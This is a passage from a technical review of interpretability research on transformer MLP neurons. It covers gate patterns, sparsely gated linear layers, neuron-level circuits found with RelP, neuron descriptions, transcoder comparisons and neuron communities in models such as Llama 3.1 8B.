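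The cougar experiment therefore has no counterpart in a single transformer MLP, because lengthening the vector cannot move it to another region. The rest of the argument for regions still holds, because a region is a cone containing many directions, and adding a second feature to a vector changes its direction and can flip gates. A commenter made this point about the LayerNorm argument, and its author agreed.

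The result also holds for only one layer at a time. Suppose the residual vector is (2, 1) and the MLP adds (0, 1), giving (2, 2). If we double the residual vector to (4, 2), the MLP still adds (0, 1) because its input is normalized, and the sum is (4, 3). This sum points in a different direction from (2, 2), so gates in the next layer may differ.

Sharkey also conceded that clustering does not separate the features that a group combines. It assigns each input to one group, which can stand for a combination such as a question about an animal in the past tense. Sharkey suggested looking for directions in the space of codes, which might correspond to reusable pathways, but expected these to interact in ways that simple addition would not capture.

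### Sparsely gated linear neurons

Instead of searching an existing model for patterns that fix its computation, we can build a layer in which they do. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, describes such a layer, called sgatlin. It resembles the layer in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, where a router picks single neurons by combining two halves of a key. In each of 16 parallel channels, a gating network scores the available neurons and keeps the k = 8 with the highest scores. The channel's output is

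Σ gᵢ (vᵢ·x) dᵢ, summed over the eight selected neurons

where gᵢ is neuron i's gating weight, vᵢ the vector it reads and dᵢ the vector it writes. The neuron has no activation function. Once we know the gating weights, the channel is a matrix, Σ gᵢdᵢvᵢᵀ, with a rank of at most 8. The whole layer's matrix has a rank of at most 128, and neurons outside the selection contribute exactly zero.

Schug tested the design by adding an activation function back to the neurons. The models had 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on web text and other sources with the same compute budget.

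| Layer | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| sgatlin | 18.19 |
| sgatlin with the router from *Mixture of A Million Experts* | 18.30 |
| sgatlin with Swish neurons | 20.64 |
| sgatlin with GELU neurons | 20.84 |
| sgatlin with ReLU neurons | 21.09 |

Using any of the three activation functions made the model clearly worse. At four compute budgets, with models of up to 4 billion parameters, sgatlin was also competitive with plain MLPs, SwiGLU layers and two kinds of mixture of experts. Schug matched the models on arithmetic operations, not training time, and current chips run dense layers more efficiently than sparse ones.

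Schug concludes that selecting the top neurons is enough to make the layer nonlinear, but the formula contains another nonlinearity. The layer multiplies each score by vᵢ·x, and both are linear in x. For a fixed selection, the layer is therefore bilinear, and two inputs that select the same neurons can still get different matrices. The premise that the gates fix the computation holds by construction if "the gates" means the list of gating weights, but not if it means only the on-off pattern, as in a ReGLU layer.

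### Circuits in children's stories

For the interpretability study, Schug trained a four-layer sgatlin model on TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories for small children. Schug recorded the gating weights for each token in 128 stories the model had not seen, and measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between them.

A two-dimensional map of the second layer's gating weights for the 100 most frequent tokens showed distinct clusters. Punctuation marks formed several clusters, forms of "to be" lay close together, and characters' names lay near pronouns. Input tokens explained only some of the clusters.

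Schug then took a new sentence about a dog named Max, who "had a red collar that he wore every day", and searched for the closest circuits in the next-to-last layer. These are the five nearest neighbors for four of its tokens:

| Token | Tokens with the nearest circuits | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| dog | dog (four times), bunny | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Max | Mia, Max, Spot, Amy, Max | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| collar | dress, shirt, doors, wheel, shield | 0.12 to 0.18 |
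| wore | of, could, do, looks, of | 0.43 to 0.55 |

The neighbors of "dog" and "Max" are what we hope to see, and those of "collar" are all things that a character or object in the story has. For "wore", the nearest circuits are far away and have no apparent connection.

The token "big" in the sentence had four neighbors at a distance of zero, apart from rounding error. All four came from passages containing "time, there was a big", apparently from the stock opening "Once upon a time". A left-to-right model computes the same thing from the same words, so the circuit repeated exactly in these passages. The next neighbor, where the text differed, was 0.15 away.

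The objection to Black and colleagues' clusters and neighbors also applies to these. All the scores in a layer come from one linear projection of the input to 128 numbers, so similar inputs tend to get similar gating weights with or without training. Searching the input vectors themselves might find the same neighbors. Some of the structure also comes from the router's design, because neurons that share half a key tend to be active together.

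Schug's patching experiment is more informative because it changes only the gates. It uses facts that the stories often repeat, such as "The turtle was slow". Schug gives the model "The turtle was" and, at chosen layers and positions, replaces the gating weights with those recorded for a different noun, which the stories pair with a different adjective. The selected neurons still receive the original sentence's vectors.

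Let m be the model's preference for the original adjective over the other one, measured as a difference in their scores before the softmax. The effect of the patch is

(m after patching − m for the original noun) / (m for the other noun − m for the original noun)

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it had the same effect as replacing the noun.

The effects were only moderate. They were larger when Schug patched the gates at the noun than at "was", which suggests that the model retrieves the association as soon as it processes the noun. Patching the second layer had the largest effect of any single layer, but patching all four layers at once had a much larger effect. The gates therefore carry part of the association between a noun and its adjective. The rest may lie in the embeddings, as Schug suggests, or in the vectors that the selected neurons take as input.

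### Exact patterns hardly repeat in SwiGLU models

An sgatlin layer selects at most 128 neurons per token. A layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 gates, which allow far more patterns than there are tokens in the model's training text. The number of possible patterns matters because small differences between inputs are enough to keep them from producing the same few patterns repeatedly.

With random gate vectors, two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.99 would differ in about 650 of the 14,336 gates. The inputs would have to be within about 0.013° of each other to differ in fewer than one gate on average. Trained gates are not random, and many probably stay closed on most text. But even if two related inputs matched on each gate with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, the chance of a match on all 14,336 would be only about 1 in 1.7 million.

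A catalog would therefore have to contain groups of similar patterns, which requires a measure of similarity. The Hamming distance is the simplest, but it counts every gate equally. It is also most sensitive to pre-activations near zero, where a small change can flip a gate even though the gate value of a ReGLU or SwiGLU neuron stays close to zero.

The three-neuron ReGLU layer from earlier shows the problem. The table compares the input (2, 1.9), whose gate values are 2, 1.9 and 0, with two other inputs. The distance between effective matrices is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

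| Second input | Its gate values | Gates that flip | Cosine distance between gate values | Distance between effective matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2.1) | 2, 2.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.42 |
| (2, 0.1) | 2, 0.1, 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 3.6 |

The Hamming distance from the starting point is zero for (2, 0.1) and greater than zero for (2, 2.1). But (2, 2.1) is closer to the starting point when the effective matrices are compared. It is also closer by the cosine distance between gate values, the gated-MLP counterpart of the measure that Schug uses.

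Gate values alone still omit the sizes of the pieces they scale. If Δᵢ is the difference between neuron i's gate values on two inputs, the squared distance between the effective matrices is

Σᵢ Σⱼ ΔᵢΔⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)(vᵢ·vⱼ)

A change in a gate contributes more to the distance if its neuron has long up and down vectors, and changes in two neurons can cancel if their pieces are similar. This formula is exact for any gated MLP, including SwiGLU, and doesn't require deciding which gates count as open. However, it treats all input directions as equally important, so a neuron whose up value is nearly always zero on real text could contribute a lot to the distance even though it barely affects the model's behavior.

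For smooth activation functions, Sharkey suggests replacing the ones and zeros of a code with numbers between 0 and 1. In a SwiGLU layer, these would be the sigmoids of the gate pre-activations. These soft codes remove the jump at zero, but a neuron with tiny weights still counts as much as one with large weights. The codes are also almost the same for gate pre-activations of 5 and 10, although the gate value doubles.

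Even a good catalog of patterns for one layer would not describe the whole model. If 100 groups of patterns were enough to describe each of 32 layers, the groups could combine in up to 100³², or 10⁶⁴, ways. Text would produce only a small fraction of these combinations, but those might not recur. A gate pattern that spans several blocks also omits the attention weights, so it would not determine the computation even if every MLP used ReLU. Black and colleagues list the extension to attention as an open problem.

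### Partial patterns

Gate patterns recur more often if we ignore most of the neurons. Researchers in formal verification have made this precise for ReLU networks. A verifier is a program that proves a property holds for every input in a region, which testing individual examples cannot do. Usually the region is a small box around a known image, and the property is that the network gives every image in the box the same label.

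Such boxes are too small to contain other real images of the same thing. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) therefore replaces the box with a partial activation pattern, in which some neurons must be on, others must be off, and the rest can be either. The pattern for each handwritten digit in MNIST includes a neuron if it was in the same state on at least a chosen share of that digit's training images. Lowering the share adds neurons, which makes the pattern stricter. The table adds up the paper's results for all ten digits on the 10,000 test images.

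| Agreement required for a neuron to be included | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 90% | 778 | 0 |

At the 99% setting, each neuron in a pattern behaves as required on nearly all training images of the pattern's digit, but 22% of test images fail the condition for at least one neuron. These small rates of disagreement add up across neurons, even in networks with only four or six layers of 256 neurons.

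Geng and colleagues then used a verifier to prove that the network assigns the label 1 to every possible input that follows the 99% pattern for that digit. This pattern covers 84% of the test images of the digit, whereas boxes around the training images would have covered none. However, the proof concerns only the network's label, and an image that no person would read as a 1 could also follow the pattern.

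Many neurons in these patterns are unnecessary. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) marks each neuron 0, 1 or *, with * meaning that either state will do. One of the paper's methods changes neurons to * one at a time and keeps each change if the verifier can still complete the proof. In a small network that advises drones on avoiding collisions, this raised a pattern's coverage of one advisory's region from 26% to 32%. On VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, the researchers could estimate which neurons mattered but could not verify the result.

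Partial patterns recur because they leave some neurons free, so they no longer determine the computation. With s neurons free, a partial pattern can cover as many as 2ˢ full patterns, each with its own affine map. These maps all share one property, the predicted label. Digit classifiers have an obvious list of such properties, but a hidden layer of a language model does not. In a SwiGLU layer, the sign of a gate pre-activation also does not determine the size of the gate value, so a useful condition would probably have to specify a range. Geng and colleagues suggest dividing a neuron's output into more than two ranges as future work.

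The closest equivalent in a language model is *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), a study of GPT-2 Small, which has plain GELU MLPs. Balogh fitted the best linear approximation to the last MLP and used the remaining error on each token to measure how nonlinear the layer's computation was. Balogh then chose the eight neurons whose activity best separated slightly nonlinear tokens from nearly linear ones, and used them to give each token an eight-digit code.

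Some codes matched grammatical classes. The code with only neuron 2821 on was 41 times as common among the slightly nonlinear tokens, and it occurred mostly on words such as "the", "and" and "is". Codes with one more neuron on matched subject pronouns such as "he" and "she", or function words in past-tense narrative.

Balogh argues that on-off states capture the decision about which tokens need nonlinear processing. A classifier predicted whether a token was in the most nonlinear quarter with 79.2% accuracy from the eight neurons' on-off states and 78.8% from their exact activations. But always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time, so neither version improved much on that baseline, and their similar accuracy is weak evidence for the claim. Exact activations predicted the size of the layer's output better, explaining 36% of its variance compared with 22% for on-off states.

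A second set of neurons predicted how much the layer mattered. Seven neurons were usually on for nearly linear tokens, and an eighth, number 2123, was usually off. Where all seven were off, neuron 2123 was on for 94.7% of tokens, and removing the whole MLP raised perplexity on those tokens by 43%. Where all seven were on, neuron 2123 was on for 0.5% of tokens, and removing the MLP raised perplexity by 10%.

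Balogh calls the relationship between neuron 2123 and the other seven a hard "IF/ELSE", which is too strong because neuron 2, one of the seven, was also on for about 32% of the tokens that activated neuron 2123, going by Balogh's counts. The relationship was absent in an untrained GPT-2, but the reported comparison uses the same neuron numbers, which have no special role in a network with random weights. A stricter control would search the untrained network for its own best set of neurons. The clean version of the pattern also did not appear in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large.

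Turning off neuron 2123 changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. A partial pattern can therefore be a good indicator of what a layer is doing without being part of the mechanism. The grammatical codes also depended heavily on neuron 2821, which was on in 19 of the 20 codes that best distinguished slightly nonlinear tokens.

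## The single gated neuron as the unit of analysis

Much of the meaning of Balogh's eight-neuron codes came from one neuron, number 2821. If single neurons carry the information, we may not need the pattern around them. We could describe each neuron once and then note which ones are active on a given input. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336). A catalog of them would be long but possible to write, whereas even one layer has far too many possible gate patterns to list.

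Each entry can be short because a neuron always writes the same vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to the residual stream to push a model towards some behavior. A gated neuron also adds a fixed vector, its down vector, to the residual stream, and the context determines the sign and size.

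Since a gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, many researchers treat the neuron as two units, which Cammarata calls its poles. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, work out what each pole responds to. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the neuron activation is close to the product g·u. If the gate and up vectors are also orthogonal and equally long, this product is most positive for inputs along their sum and most negative for inputs along the gate vector minus the up vector. For a gate vector of (1, 0) and an up vector of (0, 1), these directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). They are orthogonal, so the two poles can respond to unrelated things.

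This approach is useful only if a behavior depends on few enough neurons to trace and each neuron's role stays similar across contexts.

### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions almost intact, as inneratom-ai found. A single behavior may need far fewer. Arora and colleagues measured how many Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, using a standard benchmark with four sentence templates:

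| Template | Start of the sentence | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each sentence has a counterfactual partner with the other grammatical number, such as "The parent" for "The parents". For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find a circuit and another 40 to test it.

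Let m be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, before the softmax. Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on m, kept the top ones as the circuit and replaced all the others with their average activations. They then computed two ratios:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the circuit replaced − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

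where m₀ is the value of m when averages replace every neuron. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness, despite the name, is 0, because the rest of the model should be unable to do the task without it.

Earlier circuit studies had often treated the MLP's outputs, the 4,096 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream, as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the layer's 14,336 activations before the down projection. This made circuits about 100 times smaller for the same faithfulness, even though each layer has more activations than outputs to choose from.

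They attribute the difference to the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately and so makes meaningful quantities more likely to correspond to single neurons. Nothing similar applies to the output coordinates. One neuron's down vector usually has nonzero entries in all 4,096 coordinates, so a computation that depends on a single neuron looks spread out in the output.

Arora and colleagues also compared neuron circuits with circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. They used existing autoencoders with eight times as many features as the decomposed vectors have dimensions, and they allowed circuits to include the autoencoder's error. With integrated gradients, a common ranking method, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than feature circuits. With RelP (relevance patching), this difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and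 completeness.

The circuit's 200 neurons may include fewer than 200 distinct ones, because the same neuron at two token positions counts twice. The test also replaced only MLP neurons, while the attention layers kept moving information between tokens, so the circuit covers only the MLPs' part of the task.

The tie with sparse autoencoders may also depend on which dictionary is used. Shabalin and Piotrowski made a similar comparison between neurons and transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with few active features. They compared graphs of the main influences on a prediction, at 10 to 100 active features. The published Gemma Scope transcoders accounted for more of the prediction than neurons did, but another kind of transcoder did not.

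### How RelP assigns credit

Replacing neurons' activations one at a time to measure their effects would take hundreds of thousands of runs. Gradients estimate every neuron's effect at once, but a plain gradient describes only tiny changes, and a transformer's nonlinear steps can make it misleading for large ones. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient over several points between the counterfactual activation and the real one. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which required ten backward passes.

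RelP needs only one. It runs the model normally and then computes gradients as if three sets of numbers were constants:

- the sigmoid inside each SiLU
- the attention weights
- the number by which each normalization step divides

It also halves the gradient at each product of gate and up value, so that the credits add up to the quantity they explain. A neuron's score is

(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

where v(x) is the neuron's activation on the sentence and v(x′) its activation on the counterfactual. For text without a natural counterfactual, the second activation is set to zero. Neurons still gave much smaller circuits than the MLP's outputs in that setting, which matters because most real text does not come in matched pairs.

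The constants affect only the ranking of neurons. Arora and colleagues test a circuit in the original model, where every gate and attention weight can change when neurons are replaced. A poor linear approximation could therefore make them choose the wrong neurons, but it could not make a bad circuit score well.

The same gradients give the edges, which are the connections between neurons. An edge's weight is the source neuron's activation times the gradient of the target neuron's activation with respect to the source's. Arora and colleagues found that direct edges, which leave out routes through other MLPs, worked best. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of over 80%. That is too many for a person to read through, though a person could read through 200 neurons.

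### Why a gate opened

An edge computed with a constant sigmoid traces what passed through a gate, given how far the gate was open. It does not explain why the gate was open. Suppose that three upstream neurons feed a SwiGLU neuron. Neuron A adds 2 to its gate pre-activation, neuron C adds 1 to its up value, and neuron B, when active, subtracts 8 from the gate pre-activation. With a constant sigmoid and halved products, the edges are:

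| Upstream neuron | Acts on | Edge when B is silent | Edge when B is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gate, +2 | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| B | Gate, −8 | 0 | −0.010 |
| C | Up value, +1 | 0.88 | −0.007 |
| Resulting neuron activation | | 1.76 | −0.015 |

The edges add up correctly in both cases. But when B is inactive, A and C get the same weight, although A opens the gate and C supplies the value that passes through it. The result is worse when B is active, because B lowers the neuron's activation from 1.76 to almost zero, yet its edge has a size of only 0.01. Any method that prunes weak edges would remove the edge that explains why the neuron's activation is so low.

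It would help to record an upstream neuron's contributions to the gate pre-activation and the up value as separate edges. If the neuron has activation h and down vector d, its gate edge is h(w·d) and its up edge is h(v·d), where w and v are the target's gate and up vectors. Both edges need rescaling by the normalization step. The gate edges from all sources add up exactly to the gate pre-activation, before the sigmoid is applied, so B's gate edge is −8 whether or not the gate ends up closed.

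We can also use the two edges to predict the effect of removing a source. If the source's gate edge is α and its up edge is β, removing it changes the target's activation from SiLU(g)·u to SiLU(g − α)·(u − β). Removing B from the example gives SiLU(2)·1, or 1.76, which is correct if the normalization stays fixed.

Gate edges would make the graph larger, because each connection has two numbers and the graph has to include the many closed neurons. Most closed gates need no explanation, because the neuron would have been irrelevant even if its gate were open. We would need to find the few whose opening would have changed the prediction. Gate edges would also leave the attention weights unexplained. RelP holds those constant too, so its edges follow information from one word to another but don't explain why the model attended to the first word.

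In the agreement experiment, the circuit can pass the test without a neuron like B if B holds a gate shut on every sentence, because replacing B with its average preserves the effect. If B closed the gate on only some sentences, the average would be wrong for all of them, and faithfulness would fall. The high faithfulness of the 200-neuron circuit therefore suggests that such switching by neurons outside it contributes little to agreement. This may not hold for tasks where the model has to suppress a plausible but wrong answer.

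### From Dallas to Austin

Verb agreement involves little reasoning. For a harder case, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model can first find the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. Anthropic researchers had reported these two steps in a different model in 2025, using transcoder features, so Arora and colleagues tested whether the steps could also be seen in single neurons.

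For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues used RelP to find 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the summed scores of the top five next tokens. They then read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, which match those in the 2025 work: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

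To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in the expected direction for every group except "state", five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

One neuron in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. Arora and colleagues scaled its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. In most cases, changing this activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state, as if the model had stopped after the first step.

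The diagram of six groups covers only 23 neurons, 9% of those that passed the threshold. Arora and colleagues chose these neurons because their descriptions made sense, and left out 12 others by hand. The interventions show that the chosen groups matter, but the other 234 neurons could have a role that the two-step explanation omits. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They say their later pipeline, which groups and describes neurons automatically, largely addresses this.

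### Modes and descriptions

Both the grouping and the interpretation of this circuit depended on short descriptions of neurons, which will often be wrong if neurons have several unrelated roles. Tigges and colleagues examined this possibility in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, defining a role by a neuron's connections instead of by the texts that activate it.

For each context, they traced which upstream neurons drove the neuron and which downstream neurons used its output. They then clustered these small circuits into what they call modes. Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron takes part in the same computation on both. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest, and neurons with more than one mode had only a few. One neuron responds mostly to Colorado, with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

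Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a description of each. Three tests measured how good the descriptions were:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to decide whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description. Putting the predictions in place of the removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
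- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write new text, and the text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text is the easiest of these tests. A random passage will seldom mention Colorado, so even a vague description like "places in the western United States" could score well. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a stricter test. The simulation result is stronger evidence, because a vague description would not predict how strongly the neuron responds to each word. However, the result applies only to strong activations, and the 73% is a share of the repairable damage, not of all the damage.

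Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely a description can predict it. But they had to restore the double-negative activations to recover the model's reasoning, which shows that weak activations can matter too.

### One output for unrelated inputs

Much of the evidence against neurons as units of analysis comes from lists of the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap argue for looking instead at what a neuron contributes to the output. Their "John" neuron activates for two unrelated subjects, the password cracker and the Gospel author, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. An automatic description of when it activates does not mention the name.

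Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They used the J-lens, a linear map that converts a vector inside the model into a list of words, to find out what a down vector contributes. Researchers compute the lens by averaging Jacobians over many token positions, and noisy positions can corrupt the average (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The 1% figure therefore depends on the quality of the lens as well as on the neurons. A contribution that only later layers can use, and that corresponds to no word, would be hard to detect with the lens.

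Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If the meaning changed from layer to layer, a catalog would need a separate vocabulary for each one.

Part 2 tested whether neurons are useful in practice, selecting them by their descriptions and outputs, with no training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Their down vectors steered the model about as well as trained steering vectors. Such tests are a useful complement to descriptions, because a neuron that someone has misunderstood would be a poor detector.

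Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, in 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Part of the change comes from how a job is defined. Cammarata explains many apparently mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role grows during training as a branch grows side branches. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. But almost any two things can seem related given enough intermediate steps, so such a history is convincing only if someone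 has observed it during training. Cammarata reports observing this for some neurons.

He acknowledges that the number depends heavily on judgment. Including weaker activations brings in more loosely related material. One neuron, for example, activates strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on topics including other voyages and steam engines. An automatic tool mistakenly reported unrelated jobs for this neuron because it looked only at earlier words, when the neuron was often predicting that "boat" came next. Cammarata thinks the reasons things share a neuron matter more than a single score. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to test the 90% claim.

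### Neurons that a second network rediscovers

Shabalin and Piotrowski provide evidence that does not depend on a judgment about what counts as a single concept. A transcoder can use any directions to imitate an MLP, so nothing in its design requires its features to match neurons. They called a feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

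In 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up a small part of the dictionary but often about half of the active features in late layers. In the late layers of Gemma 3, their share of feature activations rose from 57.9% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 82.8% in the 27-billion-parameter model. In early layers, their share was often close to zero.

Neuron features were also more likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start. With 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 that reappeared were neuron features. They conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, but their larger dictionaries fit that conclusion less well. With a million features, only 10,500 of the 22,000 that reappeared were neuron features.

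A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature. When the samples came from the whole range of activations, neurons were noticeably harder to interpret. Tigges and colleagues and Cammarata also report that neurons are easiest to interpret when they activate most strongly.

Neurons did far worse on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and, for each, chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. They checked whether the text that activated each one most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases when they used transcoder features and for almost none when they used neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. A dense model may have too few neurons to give each phrase its own, and may therefore have to represent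 phrases with combinations of neurons.

### Several concepts in one gate vector

A combination can also sit inside a single neuron. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, developed a method called ROTATE that splits one weight vector into several directions without running the model on any text. The steps are:

1. Convert the weight vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary.
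2. Search for a nearby vector whose scores have a higher kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few words have extreme scores and the rest have scores near the average.
3. Record this vector as a "vocabulary channel", hide the words that made it stand out and search again.

Neurons already known to encode a single concept tend to have high kurtosis, which is the reason for using this measure. In OLMo-7B, their median kurtosis was at the 95th percentile of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

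Avrahamy and colleagues applied the method to 100 neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, with 50 searches per vector. On the input side, they split the gate vector into channels, then had a language model describe each channel and write texts that matched the description. A channel passed if these texts activated the neuron significantly more than neutral texts did. The table shows the share of channels that passed, alongside the result for the better of two methods based on sparse autoencoders.

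| Model and layer | ROTATE | Sparse autoencoder | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

They also deleted single channels. If w is the gate vector and c is a channel of length 1, the edited gate vector is w − (w·c)c. The deletion weakened the neuron's response to texts that matched the channel and preserved its response to others. For example, suppose a gate vector (1, 1) combines two concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Deleting the first leaves (0, 1), so an input of (3, 0) no longer opens the gate, while (0, 3) opens it as far as before.

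Some of this selectivity follows from the algebra. Deleting any direction c lowers the gate pre-activation by (w·c)(c·x), which is largest for inputs that point along c, whether or not c means anything. The number of channels doesn't measure the number of concepts, because 50 searches return 50 vectors for every neuron. Better evidence that the channels are meaningful is that texts written from the descriptions activated the neuron, and that descriptions combining all of a neuron's channels won two to three times as often as those based on its strongest examples.

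ROTATE and the "John" neuron are compatible because a gate vector can combine several triggers while the down vector keeps one purpose, so that different inputs produce the same effect. But Avrahamy and colleagues also split down vectors and could remove the promotion of one concept at a time, which is harder to reconcile with one purpose per neuron. Shone and Dunlap counted how often two unrelated concepts appeared together in sampled contributions, not how many directions a vector contains. A down vector could hold several related concepts, or an unrelated one too weak for the lens to show, without raising their count.

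Researchers also disagree about what to expect in theory. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from the view that each neuron activation contributes to several features in a context-dependent way. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly.

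Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that this compression happens in the residual stream but not in the neurons. It is much more necessary in the residual stream, where 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B share 4,096 dimensions. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would add too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. This expectation rests partly on toy models and applies only to networks near full capacity.

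### Contexts outside the test data

The counts of jobs and modes all depend on the text researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this objection to the work of Cammarata and of Tigges and colleagues. One purpose of interpretability is to predict how a model will behave in untried situations, where an explanation that works on familiar text may fail. An explanation should at least be more informative than reading the prompt.

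The post contains a question about which texts went into the Goodfire studies and suggestions for several kinds to add. These include patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, strings of random words, "glitch tokens" (rare tokens that cause strange behavior), system prompts (which set a model's instructions), and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The post had no replies when this was written.

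Shone and Dunlap already list explanations that change with the dataset among the reasons the field turned away from neurons. Rare modes are especially easy to miss. A mode that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about ten times in a corpus of 10 billion. If the neuron activates more strongly in its main role, none of those ten would appear in a list of its top examples.

The synthesis test of Tigges and colleagues goes beyond the corpus, but it starts from a description and looks for stronger examples of the role described, so it would not reveal an unrelated second role. ROTATE works from the weights, so it could detect a channel that no text in a sample had activated. In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap also worked from the weights, comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original. Their method could find some hidden trained behaviors without anyone first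 finding the text that triggers them.

### Knowledge spread over many neurons

Even perfect descriptions of single neurons may not explain a fact or rule that is spread across many of them. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They argue that facts are still readable despite being spread out, because the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. A researcher could then follow several understandable partial routes to the answer, but would have to find all of them before claiming to have removed the fact or to know everything the model uses it for.

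In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together. They recorded the five most influential neurons in each of 30 layers of Llama-3.1-8B on about ten million prompts, linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and divided the resulting network into communities.

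One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". They used KL divergence to measure how much each intervention changed the probabilities of the next token, with zero meaning no change.

| Change to the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
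| Remove all neurons except four that are among the most influential on over 20% of prompts | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and those four | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers preserve these predictions almost completely. Removing the six alone did more damage than removing nearly everything, possibly because some of the remaining neurons push the predictions towards other words.

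Removing any one neuron in the community did almost no damage, though, and the predictions broke down only when several were removed. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. A researcher who tests neurons one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of the six has anything to do with "an". GPT-2's neuron 2123, whose removal barely changed perplexity, might be part of a similar group.

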